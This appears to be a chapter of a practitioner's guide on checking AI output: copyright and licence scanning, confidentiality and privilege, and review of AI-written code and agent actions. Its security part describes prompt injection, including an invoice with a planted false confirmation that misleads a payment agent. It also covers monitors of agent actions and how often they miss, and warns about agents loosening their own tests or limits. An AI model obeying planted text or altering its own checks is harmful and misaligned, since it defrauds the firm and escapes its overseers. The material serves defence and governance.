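Software can compare a draft with far more material than anyone could read. A typical similarity search for code divides a function into overlapping runs of, for example, 30 tokens, calculates a hash for each run, and looks for the same hashes in an index of public code. A function of 100 tokens contains 71 such runs. Changing one token alters at most 30 of them, so at least 41 still match. But changing the 30th, 60th and 90th tokens alters every run, and the search finds nothing. Better tools ignore changes to variable names, but they can also miss a thorough paraphrase.

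A match doesn't prove infringement, since two programmers may write the same short sorting routine because there are few sensible ways to write it. Someone has to judge how long and distinctive the match is, and whether a licence allows the use. A search for shorter matches finds more copying but gives that person more false alarms.

A licence scanner lists the outside packages that a program uses and reads the licences they declare. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, allow almost any use if the copyright notice stays in place. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, generally require anyone who distributes a program containing the code to offer the program's source code on the same terms. A single copyleft package can therefore be a serious problem for a company that sells closed-source software.

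A scanner that reads only declared licences will miss a function that an AI system reproduced without its licence notice. It would also have accepted the false licence on the *Quake* routine. A firm therefore needs both a licence scan for packages and a similarity search for copied fragments. For images, a reverse image search can find near-duplicates, but it may miss a famous character drawn in a new pose.

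### What indemnities ask of the user

Many AI suppliers promise to defend business customers against infringement claims over outputs, but only under certain conditions. The version Microsoft announced in 2023 required customers to use the product's built-in filters and not try to generate infringing material. GitHub's terms for Copilot at that time did not protect customers unless they had set the filter for matches with public code to "block". A developer who turned the filter off because it interrupted the work could therefore have left the employer without protection.

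OpenAI's terms from late 2023 contained similar conditions and several more. They excluded output that the customer knew or should have known was likely to infringe, output generated from material the customer had no right to use as input, and output the customer had modified or combined with other products. The first exclusion means that a firm can't ignore a match found by its own search.

Rewriting a draft is one of the few ways to gain copyright in it, but under the exclusion for modified output, it may also release the supplier from its promise to cover infringement claims. A firm that expects to edit heavily should negotiate this exclusion, or at least ask for wording that excludes a claim only when the edit caused the infringement.

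### A module drafted by AI

In this invented example, a company that supplies software to American insurers ships a module that calculates payments for water damage. An AI system drafted the module, and T. Ilves, a developer, reviewed it. The finished module has 1,200 lines in 40 functions.

| Item | What Ilves records |
|---|---|
| Tool | The model version, the prompts, and the filter for public code set to "block" |
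| Kept as drafted | 25 functions, 735 lines |
| Rewritten | 8 functions, 240 lines, with a note on why Ilves chose a different structure |
| Written by people | 7 functions, 225 lines |
| Arrangement | Ilves decided how to divide the module and what each part passes to the next |
| Licence scan | 12 packages: 10 permissive, one under the GPL, one with no stated licence. Ilves replaced the last two. |
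| Similarity search | One function of 45 lines matched a public GPL project. A colleague who had seen neither version wrote a new one from a description of what it should do. |

The company had to remove the package with no licence because it had no clear right to use the package without the owner's permission. The colleague worked from a description because a developer who has just read the copied function might accidentally reproduce parts of it.

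Ilves should save the AI system's draft untouched before editing it. The company's version-control software can then show exactly which lines people changed, and in three years that record will be more convincing than Ilves's memory. If the company registers the module, it should claim the human parts and disclose the rest. Reed Smith likewise recommends documenting human selection and arrangement.

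The record supports a claim to the 225 lines that people wrote and perhaps to the 240 they rewrote, but line counts show how much work people did, not how creative it was. Software copyright also excludes code dictated by the program's function, so a formula for water damage may leave little room for original expression. The 735 unchanged lines, about 61 per cent of the module, probably have no copyright of their own. The company can still protect some of them by keeping the source code secret or restricting its use by contract.

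The searches can't clear the module completely either, because they don't cover private code and may miss a close paraphrase. They also don't cover patents, which a company can infringe even if it developed the same method independently. Finding relevant patents would take a separate search, and Ilves's sign-off should list patents under "not checked".

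## Personal data, trade secrets and client confidences

A company that protects its code by keeping it secret has to control what its developers paste into AI tools. An insurer has to do the same with medical reports, and a law firm with clients' letters. People who work with AI in such firms have to protect the information they enter as well as check the output.

### The path of one hospital report

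Suppose a guest slips on the wet kitchen floor in claim 4417, breaks a wrist and claims against the householder's liability cover. The hospital report names the guest, describes the fracture and mentions an antidepressant. Keller gives the report to an AI tool and asks for a summary.

The whole report leaves Keller's control at that moment. Keller could have removed irrelevant pages first, and the insurer could have supplied a tool whose provider has promised confidentiality. The choice to share files is easier to overlook with an agent. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case, kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive and let OpenAI's Codex agent work in that folder. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that a federal magistrate judge ruled on 2 December 2026 that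 giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. Anyone who gives an agent access to a folder is therefore making a decision about every file in it.

The provider may then store the report, the summary and backups of both. Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed*, explains that the model itself turns text into numbers and keeps no readable copy. But the service around the model often keeps the text, which lets users reopen old conversations. Only the provider can delete those copies, and the insurer must rely mainly on the contract to make it do so. A court order required Tillman to certify that he could delete Airbnb's information from the tool. Robinson recounts that he said he could erase his own folder but couldn't vouch for the provider's retention and backups, even though he had a business account.

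Some providers offer zero data retention, which means they store neither prompts nor outputs, with some exceptions. This leaves fewer copies to leak, but also less evidence. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department, in a memo of 3 December 2026, told prosecutors to consider whether a company can reconstruct what its staff and its AI system did, and cited zero data retention as an example. An insurer could use zero data retention and keep its own log, but it would have to protect that log as carefully as the original file.

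Unless the contract forbids it, the provider may also train a model on the report. Fields thinks a single document is lost among billions of others, which is broadly right for a text that appears only once. The provider's staff are a more immediate concern, because they may read conversations to check for abuse or improve the product. Fields therefore suggests asking whether the provider reserves the right to let a person see the data. That is a good first question, but even if the answer is no, the provider may keep the report for years, and in that time someone could steal it or a court could order its disclosure.

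Colleagues at the insurer may come across the report through a search tool that splits documents into passages, indexes them and gives the model those that best match a question. If the tool doesn't apply the permissions on the original files, someone in marketing who asks about customers' health could receive the guest's details. The system's owner can prevent this by having the tool check the employee's permissions for each document before passing any of it to the model. Deleting the original report leaves the indexed passages in place until someone deletes them too.

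Finally, the output can reveal something to the wrong person. A letter telling the householder about the claim might mention the guest's antidepressant. The tool might also infer that the guest has depression, although doctors prescribe some antidepressants for pain. To catch both mistakes, Keller has to consider who will receive the letter as well as whether it is accurate.

AI notetakers create a similar problem. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) describes a Delaware judgment from August in which AI transcripts of board meetings served as a second record alongside the official minutes. Anyone who turns on transcription is deciding to create such a record.

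### Three kinds of duty

In the EU, the GDPR governs what the insurer does with the hospital report. Under the principle of purpose limitation, the insurer may use the report to settle the claim, but generally not for an unrelated purpose such as training a general model. Data minimisation means using only what the purpose requires, which would normally exclude the mention of the antidepressant. A provider that acts only on the insurer's instructions is a "processor", and the two need a contract that limits the provider to that role. If the provider uses the report for its own purposes, it becomes legally responsible for that use, and the insurer needs a lawful basis for handing over the data.

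A firm must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, such as handling health data on a large scale. The assessment covers what the firm plans to do, whether it is necessary, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Tracing one document from entry to output is a good way to start. The insurer has to do the assessment because it must be finished before Keller gets the tool.

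Professional secrecy is an older and often stricter duty. In Germany, employees of private health, accident and life insurers commit a crime if they reveal a customer's secrets without authority. They may share these secrets with a service provider as far as the work requires, but must make sure the provider is bound to secrecy. In Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association tells lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and not to rely on a standard paragraph in the engagement letter for that consent.

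Trade secrets differ because the owner can lose the right altogether. Under EU and American law, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. If Ilves, the developer in the earlier example, pastes a payment formula into a tool whose provider has agreed to keep it confidential, the formula should remain a trade secret. If the provider may reuse or disclose the text, a competitor could later argue that the formula is no longer a trade secret.

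The steps a company takes to protect a trade secret don't have to be perfect to be reasonable, so one employee's breach need not end the protection if the secret hasn't become generally known. But a company that knows its developers routinely paste code into public tools, and does nothing about it, will find it hard to show that its steps were reasonable.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

The best-known early case was at Samsung. In March 2023 the company let employees in its semiconductor division use ChatGPT. Korean media soon reported that two of them had pasted in source code and a third had entered the contents of a recorded meeting to produce minutes. By May, Samsung had banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices.

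Later surveys suggest that this behaviour is common. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* puts the number of workers at more than 32,000. TechInformed reports that nearly half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy. *Workers are using AI faster than their employers can make rules* (Kim, 2025) reports that half of respondents in the United States had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Some 44 per cent said they had knowingly used it improperly, and 46 per cent had put sensitive information or intellectual property into public tools. If both figures cover the same people, at least a few of those who uploaded such material didn't think this was improper.

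The incident management company PagerDuty commissioned a smaller survey that asked specifically about customer data. SMBtech's *Four In Ten Australian Workers Have Entered Customer Data Into Public AI* reports that 40 per cent of 250 Australian office workers at large companies had entered customer data into public AI tools. Even if the sample was random, the true figure could be from 34 to 46 per cent. Neither survey shows how often people did this or whether anyone suffered harm. Respondents may also have under-reported behaviour that could get them disciplined.

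### Whether conversations with an AI tool are privileged

An opponent in court can also obtain a person's conversation with an AI tool. In American law, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The separate work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation.

Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to write reports about his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them. Privilege didn't apply because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations weren't confidential, since its privacy policy let Anthropic train on them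 and disclose them to third parties. Heppner also wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. The work-product claim failed because he had acted without his lawyers' direction. If they had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

Rakoff first announced this ruling in court on 10 February 2026. The same day, a Michigan magistrate judge reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, protecting the AI-assisted work of a plaintiff who had no lawyer. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*, the judge called AI programs "tools, not persons" and warned that the opposite rule would remove protection from nearly all modern drafting.

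A Colorado judge agreed in March. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) reasoned that people lose work-product protection mainly by disclosing material to an adversary, or by making it much more likely that an adversary will get it. An AI provider is not an adversary, and people still expect some privacy in their email even though it passes through other companies' systems. But the judge required Archie Morgan, the plaintiff, to name any AI tool he had used with the other side's confidential information.

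Morgan and the plaintiff in *Warner* were representing themselves, so their cases are easy to distinguish from Heppner's. A Texas case is harder to distinguish because it involved an executive who, like Heppner, had lawyers but used AI without their direction. In June, a state business court protected his ChatGPT conversations. Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the result to a broader Texas rule that covers work "by or for a party". The executive's company still had to list every document from the other side that he had entered into ChatGPT.

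Only *Heppner* denied attorney–client privilege; the other three rulings concern work product. But the judges do disagree about whether people can expect confidentiality from a public AI tool. Buying a business account doesn't by itself solve the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning extends to some enterprise tools that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. If Keller asks the insurer's approved tool whether the guest could sue, a good contract may keep the answer confidential, but the answer may still not be privileged because no lawyer took part.

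Expert witnesses may even have to disclose the AI prompts used in their work. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a judge held that the prompts an expert's team used to select documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions. The team had not kept a complete record of the prompts.

Britain's strongest warning came from the Upper Tribunal in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a case mainly about fake citations. An immigration adviser had put client emails and government decision letters into ChatGPT to improve or summarise them. The tribunal treated this as placing the information in the public domain, which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. It contrasted ChatGPT with "closed" tools such as Microsoft Copilot.

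Fields points out that nobody argued the issue or gave evidence on the technology, so the remark doesn't bind the High Court. The remark is also inaccurate, since pasting a letter into ChatGPT doesn't publish it. Copilot processes documents on outside servers too, and in Fields's view it is safer because its business terms forbid retention, training and human review. Still, until a higher court rules, a lawyer who relies on this criticism risks the client's privilege.

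### Review exposes data too

A reviewer has to see a record to judge a draft based on it, so each extra check exposes the data to another person. If each of the invented insurer's ten reviewers can open all 1,000 of a day's customer files, there are 10,000 reviewer-file pairings. Limiting each reviewer to their own 100 files cuts that to 1,000. Checking only the 200 riskiest drafts cuts it to 200, while giving all 1,000 drafts a second reader raises it to 2,000. Sign-off records create further copies of the data, so Keller should note the page of the hospital report that supports the decision instead of copying out the diagnosis.

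Redaction limits what each reviewer sees, but it can hide the evidence of an error. Suppose reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors with the full file, and redaction conceals the evidence for a fifth of errors. The detection rate falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent. Out of 40 errors a day, reviewers miss an average of 17.6 instead of 12, which costs another 1,680 euros a day. An 8-euro check is worthwhile only if a draft has more than a 4.8 per cent chance of being wrong, which is above the insurer's average of 4 per cent. The one-fifth is a guess, but the insurer could measure the real loss in detection by planting the same errors in full and redacted files.

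It's also hard to know in advance what is safe to remove. Some antidepressants cause dizziness, so a drug that seems irrelevant to a broken wrist might help explain the fall. Hiding the guest's name would make it harder to notice another patient's report filed by mistake. Replacing each name with a consistent code helps if software checks that the names behind the codes match. The insurer could also let reviewers uncover a passage after recording a reason, though they will do so only if something visible makes them suspicious.

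Too much redaction can also undermine the legal status of a review. The GDPR requires personal data to be adequate for its purpose as well as limited to what is necessary. A reviewer who can't see the relevant facts may not count as meaningfully involved, and the customer would then gain the rights that apply to automated decisions.

Restricting which AI tools may be used can reduce the need for redaction. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, the court barred the parties from putting any documents they exchanged into open AI tools (Smith, 2026, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*). The court reasoned that the parties might otherwise withhold documents or redact them extensively, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk*.

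### Which controls leave the decision to the employee

A useful input rule specifies both the information and the tool, because "don't enter sensitive data" leaves employees to guess what is sensitive. The insurer's rules might look like this:

| Information | Personal AI account | Approved tool |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy wording | Yes | Yes |
| A customer's claim file | No | Yes, for that claim only |
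| A medical report | No | Only in the claims system, after an impact assessment |
| The pricing formula | No | Named pricing staff only |
| Questions about a legal dispute | No | Only at a lawyer's direction |

Banning AI altogether is simpler. The immigration adviser told staff not to use any AI tool for work after a fake citation came to light. But unless the firm can enforce a ban, each employee still decides whether to obey it. In the PagerDuty survey, 70 per cent of Australian respondents regularly used AI at work despite company restrictions, and more than half of them had faced some form of censure, according to HR Leader.

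Employees who use an approved tool do not have to judge the provider's contract, but they still choose what to enter. The clause that Dominguez Braswell added in *Morgan* is a good minimum for such a contract. It bars the provider from training on inputs, limits disclosure to what the service needs, and gives the user a right to have confidential information deleted. The judge acknowledged that most free and cheap tools would not meet these terms, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. An approved tool also has to be good enough for employees to use. IT Brief Australia reports that 44 per cent of the Australians surveyed had used AI to get around the limits of company-approved tools, and the same share had used personal devices for work involving AI.

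Automatic blocking software takes some decisions away from the employee by scanning text before it leaves the company and stopping anything that looks like a card number or a customer's name. It is much worse at recognising a trade secret described in ordinary words, and it doesn't check what someone types into a personal phone. Employees may also assume that whatever it lets through is safe. Training leaves the whole decision with the employee and is most useful for cases that software can't recognise, such as the antidepressant in the letter to the householder.

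It is fair to hold Keller accountable for pasting the hospital report into a personal account if the rule was clear, the approved tool could do the job and there was time to use it. Keller isn't accountable for the provider's backups or the permissions on the insurer's search index, which Keller can neither see nor change. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a team that is rushing to finish a quarterly report and puts unreleased figures into an unapproved tool because it is faster. If the approved tool is too slow for the deadline, the manager who set the deadline shares the blame.

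Severe punishment can also make a leak worse. Under the GDPR, a firm generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An employee who expects to be fired for pasting in the wrong file has good reason not to mention it. If the employee stays silent, the firm cannot ask the provider to delete the file.

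## Security: approving AI-written code and AI agents' actions

A flaw in a program can expose far more files than an employee does by pasting one into the wrong tool. To catch such flaws, software firms have a second developer read new code before it goes live. The author submits a set of changes, called a pull request, which the reviewer comments on and then approves or rejects. AI systems now write many of these changes, and AI agents also take actions that may need a person's approval.

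### What a reader of code can find

A good reviewer can notice that a change solves the wrong problem or lets customers see each other's records. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists other purposes of review, including sharing knowledge, training newcomers and governance.

A reviewer reading code has to imagine how it will behave when it runs. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, cites research that ranks code review among the more effective ways to find bugs, but adds that even careful, systematic inspection misses some. Reviewers miss more when a change is large or a deadline is close, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026).

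Some faults aren't visible in the change under review. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's cloud office services failed worldwide for about a day. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* relays Microsoft's early explanation that a network upgrade had introduced a fault that stayed hidden until a later change exposed it. Someone who reviewed only the later change would probably not have found the fault. The next day, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, stopped all departures for over four hours after a contractor replaced a router. The FAA's backup also failed because it ran on the same network. Neither outage had a known link to AI.

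### How many flaws AI-written code contains

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, gave 11 new models 80 coding tasks. The best model passed 68 per cent of the security tests and six passed only 50 to 53 per cent, according to the company's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The average across the more than 100 models it has tested is 56 per cent. Models did far worse on cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, with a pass rate of 15 per cent according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026).

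AI-written code looks much better in real projects. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests made to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Among those that software could analyse, 2.9 per cent of agents' changes contained a suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6 per cent of people's. The differences between products were larger than the difference between agents and people. Within 90 days, projects had reversed 6.1 per cent of merged changes from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5 per cent of those by people, and 14.5 per cent of those from an agent called Devin.

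These results are compatible. Veracode's tasks test security, while many everyday changes probably contain nothing an attacker could use. Kraishan's software searched for known patterns, so it would not detect a missing permission check. People may also have given the agents easier work.

The kind of flaw matters more to a reviewer than the average rate of flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found a small set of recurring weaknesses in 675 of these pull requests. They included injection, where a program treats a user's input as a command, and path traversal, where a crafted file name gives access to files outside the permitted folder. Scanners can find many of these weaknesses, which leaves the reviewer more time for flaws with no recognisable pattern.

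### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

The best measurements of review load come from a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers through 196,212 pull requests. The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

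If these figures cover the same period, then for every 100 changes at the start there were 310 at the end. People commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100, so they did more real reviewing than before. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is weaker evidence about security, because a hole in a login page can go unnoticed until someone exploits it, and until then the company has no reason to reverse the change.

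Using an AI reviewer may not relieve the pressure on developers to keep up with reviews. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. Developers rated moving work back to the author, for example through a check before submission, among the most helpful strategies. That seems sensible, because authors who must first deal with the problems an AI checker flags have a reason to submit less. Of the developers asked how their work had changed, 71 per cent said their reviews now focused more on design and intent.

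Firms also release AI-generated code before their teams fully understand it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports a survey of 300 engineering leaders, who estimated that this happened with 35 per cent of such code. In the same survey, 81 per cent linked an incident in the previous six months to AI coding tools. Undo, which sells debugging software, commissioned the survey.

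### Senior sign-off and automatic standards

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, after several outages of its shopping site. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays both the report and Amazon's denial that it requires this sign-off. In its own statement, Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements and says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

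Internal documents suggest that Amazon tightened some checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a senior vice president's plan for "controlled friction" in changes to the most critical retail systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, puts the number of these systems at roughly 335. Roytburg also reports that an early version of a meeting document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that the reference was deleted before the meeting. Extra care for critical systems is therefore fairly well documented, but a sign-off rule specific to AI is not.

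It is also better to select changes for senior review by the system they affect than by whether AI helped write them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90 per cent of changes eventually carried an AI label, so a rule for AI-assisted changes would have sent almost everything to senior staff. A senior engineer also might not have caught Amazon's bad advice unless the change's author had mentioned where it came from.

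Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, has automated part of the review. Reimann, in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, describes more than 60 documents of rules marked SHOULD or MUST. Any employee with the relevant expertise can propose a document, and a named owner for that area of engineering gives final approval. An AI reviewer then flags violations but can't block changes. Breaking a MUST rule blocks a change only after a separate decision to enforce the document, which gives teams time to adapt.

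The AI reviewer flagged close to 230,000 violations in about four months and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, or 7 per cent. Reimann doesn't report how many flags were wrong or how many violations would have caused harm, so the figures measure how widely Cloudflare applies its standards but can't establish how much safer its code became. Engineers complained about waiting a few minutes for each review, so Cloudflare moved some rules into ordinary software that checks them in milliseconds. Cloudflare still holds engineers responsible for approving changes.

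### When the approver is also an AI

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, went further in September 2026 by letting an approval from its AI assistant, Copilot, count towards the number a project requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new change to the code cancels the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. If an administrator turns approvals on, a project that requires only one approval could apparently accept a change that Copilot both wrote and approved.

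That second check may add little, because a model may well repeat its own mistakes. A model from a different provider would be a better choice, though the two can still miss the same problems.

Copilot can't be held accountable for an approval. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, notes that it can't be fired and doesn't attend the meeting after something breaks. Seemann imagines a judge who can't imprison a language model but can sentence the person who signed off on the release. The person who requested the change should still be accountable for it, much as Debian's contributors are for what they submit. The manager who let Copilot approve that type of file should be accountable for deciding that no second person needed to review it.

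Smith suggests starting with low-risk files such as documentation, and keeping login and payment code for people. The advice about login and payment code is sound, but documentation that other AI tools read isn't necessarily low-risk. Amazon's outage, for example, began with an outdated wiki page.

### Limits and approvals for agents

A reviewer can reject bad code before anyone runs it, but some of an agent's actions, such as emailing a customer's file to a stranger, can't be undone. The most reliable protection is to deny the agent the access it would need to take such actions. An agent with read-only access to a database can't change a record, even if it misunderstands its task. The firm should set these limits in the database or payment system, where the agent can't alter them.

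Some agents need more power than that, and the usual safeguard is to have a person approve each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate alone proves little. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

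An experiment gives better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Anthropic paid for 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and secretly replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which another model judges each action, stopped 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent.

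The testers stopped only six commands that the automatic check missed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. That is a small gain for thousands of interruptions, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also sells the product and used the results to justify making the automatic check the default. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

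People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. Experienced users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often when a task becomes complex, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automatic check for all his coding but reviews items one by one when the work affects other teams.

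### Hostile text in a document

A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text, and it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in an email, a web page or an invoice.

Defences have improved. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 such scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8 per cent succeeded with a similar check and 19 per cent without one. OpenAI has since updated its check.

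The 720 attempts, none of which succeeded, were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and repeating a scenario doesn't make it a different attack. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 4 per cent, compared with about 0.4 per cent if all 720 attempts are counted. Real attackers can also keep trying new scenarios, so a firm should plan for the possibility that someone will misdirect its agent.

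An approver who reads only the agent's summary is badly placed to notice that hostile text has influenced the agent, because that text may have shaped the summary too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its automatic check receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. This prevents the explanations and documents from influencing the check's decision. A human approver needs the same protection, along with facts from a source the agent can't edit.

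Independent information also helps when nobody has attacked the agent. In an earlier test, the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but treated a vague request as permission. An approval should therefore name the exact action, because "clean up the old files" doesn't specify which files an agent may delete.

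### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose the invented insurer uses an agent to handle 300 invoices a day from plumbers and builders. It could sort the agent's actions like this:

| Action | Treatment | Limit or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and find the matching order | Allow and log | Changes nothing |
| Enter a matching invoice in the accounts | Allow and log | Staff can reverse it |
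| Pay a matching invoice of up to 1,000 euros to an account on file | Allow and log | 3,000 euros a day per supplier, 100,000 in total |
| Pay a larger invoice, or one that doesn't match | Ask a person | The money may be hard to recover |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Ask a person | The person phones the supplier and makes the change |
| Pay an account that isn't on file, delete records, send files to outsiders, or change its own limits or log | Block | Nobody can approve it through the agent |

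The daily limit per supplier stops anyone from avoiding the 1,000-euro threshold by splitting a large bill. Ordinary software should make the final comparison between invoice and order, because hostile text could cause the agent to wrongly report that the two match.

Suppose a 900-euro invoice arrives with a new account number and a planted sentence claiming that the insurer has already confirmed it. The agent treats the claim as true and tries to pay. The amount is too small to need approval, but the payment system blocks the transfer because the account isn't on file, and the case goes to a clerk. The clerk's screen shows the original invoice beside the account number from the supplier database, but not the agent's note that the new details are "verified". The clerk phones the supplier on the number in the original contract, because a fraudster could have put a false one on the invoice.

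Approving all 300 payments at a minute each would take a clerk five hours. If 250 go through automatically, the clerk can spend six minutes on each of the other 50 in the same time. The insurer could still lose money on small false bills from genuine suppliers, so someone should audit a random sample of the automatic payments. Several blocked actions in a row should also stop the agent until a person has checked what happened, as Claude Code does after three.

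### Tests and hard limits, or a human reader

The software engineer Robert C. Martin, known for a book on writing readable code, said in July 2026 that he no longer read any code his agents wrote. He relied on tests and other constraints instead, though Seemann notes that Martin later retreated from part of this approach. Newman and colleagues quote a stricter rule that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

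A good argument for this is that a test works as well on the thousandth change as on the first, while Anthropic's testers plainly did worse as they went on. Seemann argues that AI-driven development only has to be better than development by people, who have always released bugs, but doesn't claim that it is better yet.

Tests cover only what someone thought to test. A program can pass every test and still do something it shouldn't, such as showing one customer another's file. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes developers relying more on evidence that the agent produces, including passing tests and screenshots. If the agent also wrote the tests, that evidence may repeat its misunderstanding. When people stop reading code, firms also lose the understanding that reviewers need to repair a system when it fails.

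Reading every line is a poor use of scarce reviewers, and people at the company that doubled its output had already stopped doing it. Human review is better reserved for the few places where a mistake would do serious harm and a test is least likely to reveal it: code that controls access or payments, the design of a new feature, and the tests and limits themselves. A person should approve every change to a test or limit, because an agent that can loosen a test to make its code pass, or raise its own payment limit, has no effective limit.
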